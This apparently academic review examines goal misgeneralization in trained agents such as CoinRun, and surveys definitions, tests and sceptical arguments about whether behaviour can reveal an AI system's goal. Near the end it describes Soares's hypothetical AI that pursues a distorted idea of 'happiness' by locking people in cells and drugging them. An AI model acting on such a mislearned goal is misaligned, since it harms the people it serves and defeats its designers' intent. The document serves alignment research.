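Shah and colleagues differ from other researchers in requiring that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues require only low reward and goal-directed behaviour, and Armstrong and colleagues require only behaviour that fits some other reward throughout. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI systems to report honestly what they know, gives a fourth definition. It requires the agent to follow the best possible policy for some other goal in the new situations, while doing very badly by the intended one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues take this to show that the failure is not just one of capability. Few trained networks could meet this standard exactly.

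Suppose that a CoinRun agent receives every frame with the coin erased, and that no brief tuning could teach it to search a level ledge by ledge. It still earns full points in training. In the test, it dodges every obstacle, runs past the coins and reaches the end.

| Definition | Must the agent be able to achieve the intended goal? | Verdict on the agent that cannot see coins |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | No | Goal misgeneralization, if goals explain its runs better than goal-free rules |
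| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Goal misgeneralization |
| Friedl and colleagues | Only in part: they compare it with the best policy given what the agent observes | Depends on how much better a blind search would do |
| Shah and colleagues | Yes | Capability failure |

Shah and colleagues' verdict is attractive because the designers of this agent should restore the coin to its view before they worry about its goals. However, the verdict depends on facts that the test runs do not contain. A second agent that sees the coins and ignores them could produce exactly the same runs and would be just as useless for collecting coins. Someone who infers goals only from behaviour in the test cannot tell the two agents apart.

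The formula used by Armstrong and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it places no limit on the other reward. One could invent a reward for getting the coin when the agent's view is upright and for standing still when it is upside down. An agent that froze whenever its view was flipped would then count as misgeneralizing its goal. The accompanying text excludes this case by saying that the agent continues to act capably, but the formula omits that condition.

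In practice, experimenters check for competence more directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their maze agents by the proxy goal, which they never used in training, and also tested them on levels where the two goals agree. An agent that had lost its skill should do badly on both. The game of keys and chests had no clear proxy score, so they counted the keys that agents carried. Levels that distinguished the two goals had at most three chests within reach, so a fourth key was a sign that the agent valued keys too highly. Brown and Young separately counted runs in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin but reaches the end has shown its skill in the same run.

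### Not seeing the coin or not wanting it

Real CoinRun agents receive the coin's pixels, but a network can receive pixels without recognizing what they show. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position and competently goes to the wrong place. It is unclear whether this behaviour reflects a different goal or a lack of skill.

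With people, we can usually tell a failure to recognise something from a lack of interest in it. A man meeting a friend at a station might walk past him because the friend has grown a beard, but he then waits, telephones and apologises, which is evidence that he wanted to meet him. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is much less varied, and we would expect it to run past a coin whether it didn't recognise the coin or didn't care about it.

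Langosco and colleagues give one argument for attributing the failure to a different goal. They suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. A monster or a pit affects what happens next in a level. The coin matters only because it gives the reward and ends the level, so recognising it seems to belong with the goal. On this view, an agent that can't pick out coins has a goal that doesn't include them.

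The division between capability and goal is less natural elsewhere. In the game of keys and chests, an agent that cannot recognise keys does not understand how chests open, which is a gap in its knowledge of the environment. If the coin in CoinRun also opened a door, recognising it would become partly a capability, although the agent's ability to see it would be the same. Langosco and colleagues also say that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues nevertheless apply the idea to image classifiers, including one whose training pictures of wolves all had snow in them and which then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They describe its goal as detecting snow, but it would be just as accurate to say that it never learned to recognise wolves, since that was its whole task.

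Each of two CoinRun results is consistent both with an agent that could not recognise coins and with one that placed no value on them. Hiding the coin hardly changed the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues also found that, across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the trained system's estimates of future reward.

More varied tests might help show why an agent failed. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) observes that most interesting tasks need several abilities at once. An agent that fails to find a hidden reward in a 3D world may have a poor memory, navigate badly or not understand that hidden objects still exist. A single failure can't show which, so the paper proposes estimating several abilities together from the pattern of results across many tasks. A CoinRun experimenter could similarly vary the coin's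 surroundings, its distance and the difficulty of the route. If the agent went to coins beside a wall like the one at the end of a level, but not to coins in the open or to the same wall without a coin, it would probably be seeking coins but recognising them only in familiar surroundings.

### Whether quick tuning can settle the matter

Shah and colleagues' definition suggests another approach, which is to tune the agent briefly and see whether it starts collecting coins. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by weighting three features (cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night). Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Her past choices fit weights of 1, −5 and 2 equally well. An assistant that learned those weights would seek out expensive night flights, and in the test it books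 the available flight Alice would like least.

Shah and colleagues call what this assistant could be quickly tuned to do "a thorny question" and simply assume that tuning can set the weights directly. Under that assumption, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, which needs weights of 1, 0 and 0, but not the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for daytime legs.

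In this example, a missing capability can be distinguished exactly from a wrong goal, because the first is a missing feature and the second is a wrong weight. A CoinRun assistant with no feature for coins could not pursue them, while one that had the feature but gave it a weight of zero could pursue them but would not. Tuning the weights creates a new goal, but this is harmless because the test is meant to reveal the features, which tuning leaves unchanged.

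Neural networks aren't divided into features and weights in this way. Further training can teach a network to recognise coins and to go after them at the same time, so success after tuning may not show what the network could recognise before. Comparing the tuning with learning from scratch doesn't settle this either. An agent learning CoinRun from scratch also has to learn to run, jump and dodge monsters, so an agent that already does all this should learn to collect coins much faster, even if it has never told a coin from the background.

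A better control would be an agent trained with the coin erased from its view. Experimenters could then restore the coin and briefly tune this agent and an ordinary one in the same way. If the ordinary agent learned to collect coins no faster than the control, it probably had little useful ability to recognize coins before the tuning.

Armstrong and colleagues ran something fairly close to a tuning experiment, though their main aim was to test ACE, a proprietary algorithm for extending a learned goal to new situations. An ACE agent looked at test levels without receiving any reward and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was. The researchers selected the one that matched getting the coin, which a person could do by comparing two pictures, and then trained the agent on test levels for another 100,000 steps. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard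 agent, whose original training had lasted 2,000 times as long as this extra training. A small amount of extra training can evidently help a lot, but the ACE agent learned from new images as well as a new reward, so its improvement doesn't show what the standard agent could already recognise.

Philosophers face a similar problem when they analyse ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they assume that current language models are not agents. Their definition expresses the idea behind Shah and colleagues' extra condition, but it risks being circular, because an experimenter needs to know what the agent is capable of before attributing a goal to it, and needs some idea of its goal to know whether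 it was trying.

Harding and Sharadin also identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt as part of the test conditions. Changing the prompt therefore leaves the model the same, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters and so, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Shah and colleagues count both prompting and fine-tuning as tuning. If a better prompt stopped Gopher from asking about known numbers, that would be good evidence about Gopher itself. The CoinRun agent takes no instructions, so experimenters can only retrain it or examine its internals.

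### Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

Language models can attempt different tasks on request, which makes it possible to measure an ability without any retraining. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use this to separate what a model cannot do from what it does not try to do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

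GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from random choices, and R_able is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that random choices produce towers 15 cm high on average, that a model's abilities should allow 18 cm, and that its towers reach 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited abilities allow.

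The tasks involve three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging sixteen readings of a 10 cm block reduces the typical error from 1 cm to 0.25 cm.

To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues first gave the model the smaller task of finding the height of one block. They recorded its errors, then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of the resulting towers shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully in the larger task as in the smaller one.

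Three further tasks follow the same design. In the first, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. In the third, it must do all of this and also measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block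 once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway.

The goal-directedness measure differs from plain success. No model performed the building task with interruptions perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well with interruptions as in the simpler test of building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building alone but did no better than the others on the full task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something fairly stable about them.

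Everitt and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation made the models worse by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the main explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The researchers also varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities allowed.

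The method must still assume that a model tries hard on the small tasks. If the model were careless there too, it would appear less able than it is, and its goal-directedness would come out too high. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or a failure of planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found from the records that models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also left out runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but they are the most likely to reflect a lack of skill.

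The measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt, which is its main limitation for studying goal misgeneralization. A low score is evidence that a model had an ability and did not use it, the part of Shah and colleagues' definition that is hard to establish from the CoinRun experiments. But the score does not identify any goal the model pursued instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. Measuring each block only once is consistent with a goal of finishing promptly, but also with a habit carried over from other tasks.

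## The view that behaviour never settles on a single goal

The methods described so far choose among goals an experimenter has thought of. Sceptics argue that behaviour can never reduce the possible goals to one, however long the agent is observed and however skilful it is. Some of their arguments are mathematical proofs. Others are puzzles about what counts as a goal, several of them aimed at a recent measure of goal-directedness.

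### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Like Orseau and colleagues they start from Dennett, but they compare the goal with random guessing, not with goal-free rules. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

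MEG_U(π) = max_p E_π [ Σ_D ( log p(D | o) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the candidate goal, D is a decision, o is what the system observes when it decides, and n is the number of available actions. Each policy p predicts what a system pursuing U would do at a particular level of success. It is the most random policy that achieves that level, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The formula takes the p that best predicts the system's actual choices and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess from its accuracy.

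In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for cheese. If the mouse always went to the cheese, its MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

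The same calculation reproduces the CoinRun problem. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right. "Get the cheese" and "end up on the right" both predict every move, so both score 0.69. If the cheese is instead placed at random and the mouse still always goes right, "end up on the right" still scores 0.69, but "get the cheese" drops to 0 because the mouse moves towards the cheese only half the time. Like the earlier methods, MEG can distinguish the two goals only with a test in which they predict different moves.

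A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese, because the possible levels of success include the worst one. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since the score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

### Missing cheese and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) put the mouse in a grid with no cheese. No strategy for pursuing cheese is then better than any other, including wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition is too permissive, because every agent would count as pursuing whatever it cannot influence.

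MEG can already handle this case. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal that its decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard know the proof, but point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence for goal-directedness and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. A mouse in an empty grid may well want cheese, but nothing it does there could show this. The same proof probably covers another of the critics' examples, a stone that craves cheese but cannot move.

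In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the proof applies depends on whether the mouse's decision counts as affecting the outcome. But the formula gives 0 in either case. Since every policy ends in the black hole, only one level of success is possible, and the most random policy that achieves it is a random guess, whose accuracy the formula subtracts.

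The answer changes if the modeller describes the outcome in more detail, such as which side the mouse fell in from. A mouse that always turned right would then score 0.69 for "fall in from the left". This part of the objection holds, since the score depends on which variables the modeller records. MacDermott and colleagues list the problem among their limitations. In the extreme case, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

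### Cheese, this cheese or an end to hunger

A harder objection is that behaviour does not settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want any cheese, this piece of cheese or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now, or to claim the cheese for later. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a tennis player, who may want to win or to win by a certain margin. One can always add another condition to a goal, and if every recorded run met that condition, the longer description fits the behaviour just as well.

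MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system's MEG score is at least as high for the nearer outcome. If the mouse can end its hunger only by getting the cheese, getting the cheese will score at least as high as ending its hunger, even if the mouse cares only about hunger. They regard this as an advantage, because an observer need not look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness. But it doesn't help an observer tell which of the two goals the mouse has.

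In one of their experiments, the best-fitting goal was not the one the policy was built to pursue. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares towards a goal region, avoiding a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The researchers enlarged the goal region step by step and computed the optimal policy for each size, so they knew the true goal in every case. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies did well by it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The computed policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted the policies' behaviour better than the true goal did.

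Other agents make attribution even harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, it may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This difficulty hardly matters in CoinRun, but it would for AI systems that negotiate or compete.

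An alternative is to examine the system's internals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on the internal activations of a small language model. It could distinguish versions given feedback on one word fragment per text from versions given feedback on every fragment. They treat the sparser feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness, so their classifier tests whether a model pursues goals, not which ones. To identify the goal itself, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that networks have no readable goals, since one could presumably identify each network's task by giving it data from both. But it does suggest that examining internals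 will not automatically identify a goal when behaviour is ambiguous.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it. Dennett, who held that the patterns behind goals are real, could still accept much of this, because he allowed that two interpretations might predict a system equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions openly and keep to suitable settings.

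### Trading goals against skill

The objections so far rest on the assumption that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption and studies how a machine could infer people's preferences from behaviour when people make systematic mistakes. It models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

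"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward. The proof simply chooses a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The theorem applies to all policies, including the CoinRun agent's, so any reward function can account for everything that agent does when paired with a suitable planner.

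| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | Chooses good moves, with some errors |
| Get the coin | Chooses good moves if the coin is at the end, and otherwise tends to run past it |
| Stay away from the right-hand end | Chooses terrible moves, with some exceptions |
| Press exactly the buttons that the agent presses | Takes whatever pays immediately |
| Nothing has any value | Produces the agent's policy regardless |

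More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not eliminate the last few pairs either, even though they seem absurd. In their argument, the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy, which adds only a little code.
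2. Given the policy, a little more code produces the last two pairs in the table.
3. Those two pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, whatever it is.

A preference for simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

They also argue that the pairs people would consider reasonable are much more complex than the absurd ones. For example, a reasonable account of a shopper would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the shopper will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and they call it a conjecture. It may well hold for neural networks too, since a planner that exactly reproduced the CoinRun agent's policy would have to include every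 mistake the agent makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a sensible goal or a rational choice, which no observation can supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Goal misgeneralization experiments also rely on one. When experimenters decide that the CoinRun agent is too skilful to be a failed coin-seeker, they assume that an agent good at dodging monsters would also be good at reaching its goal. This assumption is plausible, but it does not follow from the runs.

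All five pairs yield the same policy, so while the agent stays the same, they give the same predictions on every level, including untried ones. The choice of pair matters if the agent becomes a better planner but keeps its reward function, because only an agent that had been seeking coins but planning badly would then begin to collect them. The warning that a wrong goal becomes more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable therefore depends on an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm, namely which pair is correct.

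### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the doubt from goals to agency. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that for each condition, an observer must first make a choice that the system does not determine. They call these four choices a *reference frame*. To draw a boundary around a person using a stick, for example, an observer must choose whether to count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings.

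Goals raise the same difficulty. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame. They mention one possible principle, Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal is useful for prediction.

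The argument is presented as philosophy, with a formal definition and proof left to later work. Its weakest step is from "depends on a choice" to "depends on an arbitrary choice". Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but once people agree on a frame, their measurements can be right or wrong. Similarly, if experimenters agree to judge goals by how well they predict whole runs, they will all find that "reach the right-hand end" predicts behaviour on the CoinRun test levels better than "get the coin". The argument does establish that experimenters must first agree on a standard for judging goals.

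### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even if everyone agreed on an agent's goal, they would also need to know its beliefs to predict its behaviour in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much that behaviour could vary depending on those beliefs. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

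The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects recovery. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
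| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of these patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI whose goal is for patients to recover would choose treatment 1. Now suppose all patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The training data show what happens to types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. But the data include no patients of types 2, 3 or 5 with that blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

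Past behaviour still narrows the range of preferences the AI could have, but it rules out neither treatment. Treatment 1 cures both type 1 and type 4, while treatment 0 cures only one of them, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across all patients. The remaining types make up 0.6 of the patients and could move the difference by that much in either direction, so the lead that the AI believes treatment 1 to have must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If 90% of patients had already had a blood pressure of 1, the unknown part could have moved the difference by only 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 would have been enough to show which treatment the AI prefers.

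Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching an AI in several environments can tighten these limits. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

They then relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. Suppose the AI pursues recovery by its own definition, which includes at least 90% of the patients who recover by the official one. The lowest possible lead then falls from −0.4 to −0.64 for treatment 1, and from −0.8 to −0.82 for treatment 0. Without any assumption about how the two definitions are related, both fall to −1, the value for an observer with no data.

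An observer who has seen only ordinary CoinRun levels is in a similarly bad position. Every training level had its coin at the far end, so none corresponds to types 1 and 4. An agent that wanted coins but assumed they were always at the far end would have behaved the same in training as one that wanted to reach the end.

### Training that cannot separate two goals

Friedl and colleagues examine the same gap by looking at training. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Their lemma concerns a training method that may return any agent that does as well as possible in those situations. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that leads to very different results outside training, the method may return an agent that pursues the other goal there.

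They give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, because a method that ranks two agents equally can return either. It shows only that the wrong agent may result, because it leaves out the inductive biases of real training methods.

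### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Bellot and colleagues and Friedl and colleagues describe limits on what an observer can learn from a given set of environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead lets the observer choose new environments. Satinder Singh later worked on the paper about reference frames, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

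Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, one of which, *representational* ambiguity, comes from how we write rewards down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in cents lead to the same choices as prices in dollars. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it makes no difference to behaviour. Amin and Singh treat an agent that values everything equally as a special case, because any behaviour would be consistent with its reward function.

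Ambiguity is *experimental* when reward functions that really differ fit the observed behaviour equally well. The paper illustrates this with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. Its behaviour in a second maze with different walls reveals that it does value y. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The agent goes to y, which shows roughly how the two values compare.

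If experimenters could build any environment they liked, they could recover the whole reward function by the following method.

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state, and keep the state it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best.
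3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. This shows where the state's value lies between the worst and the best.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,024 states, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and about seven more to place every other state to within 1% of the range between them.

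Amin and Singh admit that no real experimenter has this much control, so they also consider one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square is worth 10 points, five are worth 1 each and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many estimates was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square. With several mazes, the experimenter keeps only the reward functions that fit the behaviour in all of them, and chooses each new maze to eliminate as many of the rest as possible. In this setting, the experimenter may never narrow the candidates to one, but no experiment can add to them.

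### Where trained networks break the assumptions

These results depend on conditions that a trained network meets only in part.

| Assumption in Amin and Singh's proof | Does it hold for an agent like CoinRun's? |
|---|---|
| The experimenter chooses the environments | Largely: a program generates the levels, and the experimenter can run the same network on any number of them |
| The agent behaves optimally in every environment | No: it makes errors, and probably more of them in unfamiliar environments |
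| The agent has the same reward function in every environment | Unknown: it may behave as if it had different goals on different kinds of level |
| The experimenter knows every state that the reward could depend on | Only in part: a list that omits the wall cannot separate "reach the wall" from "reach the end" |

The most important assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann respond to Amin and Singh's result by arguing that the ambiguity between goals and skill is of a third kind, which observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove. If an agent can make any kind of mistake, any choice it makes in any maze may be a mistake.

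Imperfections in an agent are less harmful if the observer knows what form they take. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that trade some reward for more random behaviour according to a known formula. They prove that an observer can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by seeing it act in sufficiently different environments, or by seeing it pursue the same reward while discounting the future at two different rates. The observer must still make an assumption about the planner, here about the form of its errors.

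The need for competence also limits which environments an experimenter can use. Environments very unlike those of training may distinguish between more goals, but they are also the most likely to make the agent lose its skill. A CoinRun network has never had to choose between staying put and taking a gamble, so its response to that choice would reveal very little about its goal. A good test has to change one thing and keep nearly everything else as it was in training, which is why moving the coin works better.

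### A shrinking set of candidates

The sceptics are right that behaviour cannot single out one goal without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem establishes this even for an observer who knows everything the agent would ever do. But some candidate goals can still be better supported than others. Once an experimenter assumes that the agent is reasonably competent and lists the features its goal could depend on, each test in which the candidates would lead to different behaviour can eliminate some of them, and other researchers can repeat the test to check the result.

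Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, predicting the CoinRun agent does not require knowing whether it values the end of the level at 1 or at 10. Other candidate goals remain only because nobody has yet run the right test, and later experiments on game-playing agents have narrowed the set with such tests. The hardest candidates to rule out are those that differ only in environments where the agent would lose its skill, and those that explain a choice as a mistake.

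It is therefore safer to say which goals an agent lacks than which goal it has. The levels with a displaced coin are good evidence that the CoinRun agent does not pursue coins in any location as competently as it crosses the level, but they do not show what it pursues instead.

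## The objection that "misgeneralization" assumes the designer's goal is the natural one

Suppose further tests showed that the CoinRun agent pursues the right-hand end of the level. Saying that it *mis*generalized would still be a separate claim. In new levels, the agent kept following a rule that had earned full points throughout training. Calling this a mistake requires a standard of correct generalization, and it isn't obvious where that standard comes from.

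Nate Soares, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) that the term "misgeneralization" is misleading. The comments under his post contain several of the main arguments for and against the term.

### Two AIs that made people happy

Soares imagines two AIs that behave alike in training. Both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles.

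The first AI cares about something it represents as "making people happy". Once it is deployed and more capable, it locks each person in a heavily defended cell and gives them large doses of opiates. Its concept of happiness matched its designers' concept while it was weak, but the two differ in extreme cases that only a powerful system can bring about.

The second AI has a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as energy and memory, which happen to balance out in training so that it pleases people. Deployment upsets that balance, and the AI spends most of the universe's resources on things that involve little happiness.

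The two failures need different remedies. The designers have to make the first AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, whereas they have to get the second AI to care about one concept in the first place. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" describes the first failure poorly and the second even worse. He compares the second AI to primates that become clever enough to invent condoms. The primates aren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they barely had such a concept and weren't pursuing it.

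Soares worries that people who hear that an AI misgeneralized may conclude that it lacked skill, and that a smarter AI would understand what its designers meant. He agrees that a smarter AI probably would understand. When he wrote, the language model GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people does not count as making them happy. But an AI can understand what people mean by "happiness" and still pursue something else.

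Some commenters doubted that the two AIs differ in kind. One argued that both have the wrong goal, and that the line between one clean goal and a mixture depends on how an observer chooses to describe them. Another would not count the first AI as a case of goal misgeneralization. If its training rewarded making people happy, and drugged people count as happy, then the AI still does well on the training objective, and the designers' mistake was choosing that objective. A third commenter said the answer depends on whether drugged people really are happy. Until that is settled, we can't tell whether the AI failed at its assigned task or carried out a badly chosen one.

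The game-playing agents seem closer to the second AI. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Its interest in keys and its interest in chests had worked well together while keys were scarce, but not once keys were plentiful. It would be strange to say that this agent had a concept of opening chests and applied it too broadly.

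It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent had a concept of coins. Earlier researchers had found an internal feature that appeared to detect coins on ordinary levels. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post that announced the first version of the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) repeated the analysis on levels with displaced coins. Several features responded to scenes with coins, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none stood out as a coin detector. jbkjr and Langosco call the results somewhat inconclusive. The network reacts to coins in some way, but perhaps only as part of a familiar scene.

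### By whose standard?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that he and Soares were using "generalization" differently. Soares seemed to treat it as a mental act in which an agent extends a concept. Byrnes uses the word neutrally, for whatever determines how an agent acts in new situations after receiving rewards in others.

On this reading, the prefix "mis-" could refer to any of several standards. The agent might have gone wrong by its own standards, though the example of primates using condoms counts against this interpretation. It might have departed from some objective standard of correct generalization. Or it might have done something other than what its programmer wanted, which is all Byrnes means.

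A commenter whom Byrnes calls Joe accepted this account but still disliked the word "misgeneralization", because it suggests "some natural correct generalization". Joe proposed "malgeneralization", for an outcome that somebody didn't like, but worried that readers would take it as short for "malicious generalization". Byrnes was open to alternatives but not convinced that this one was better.

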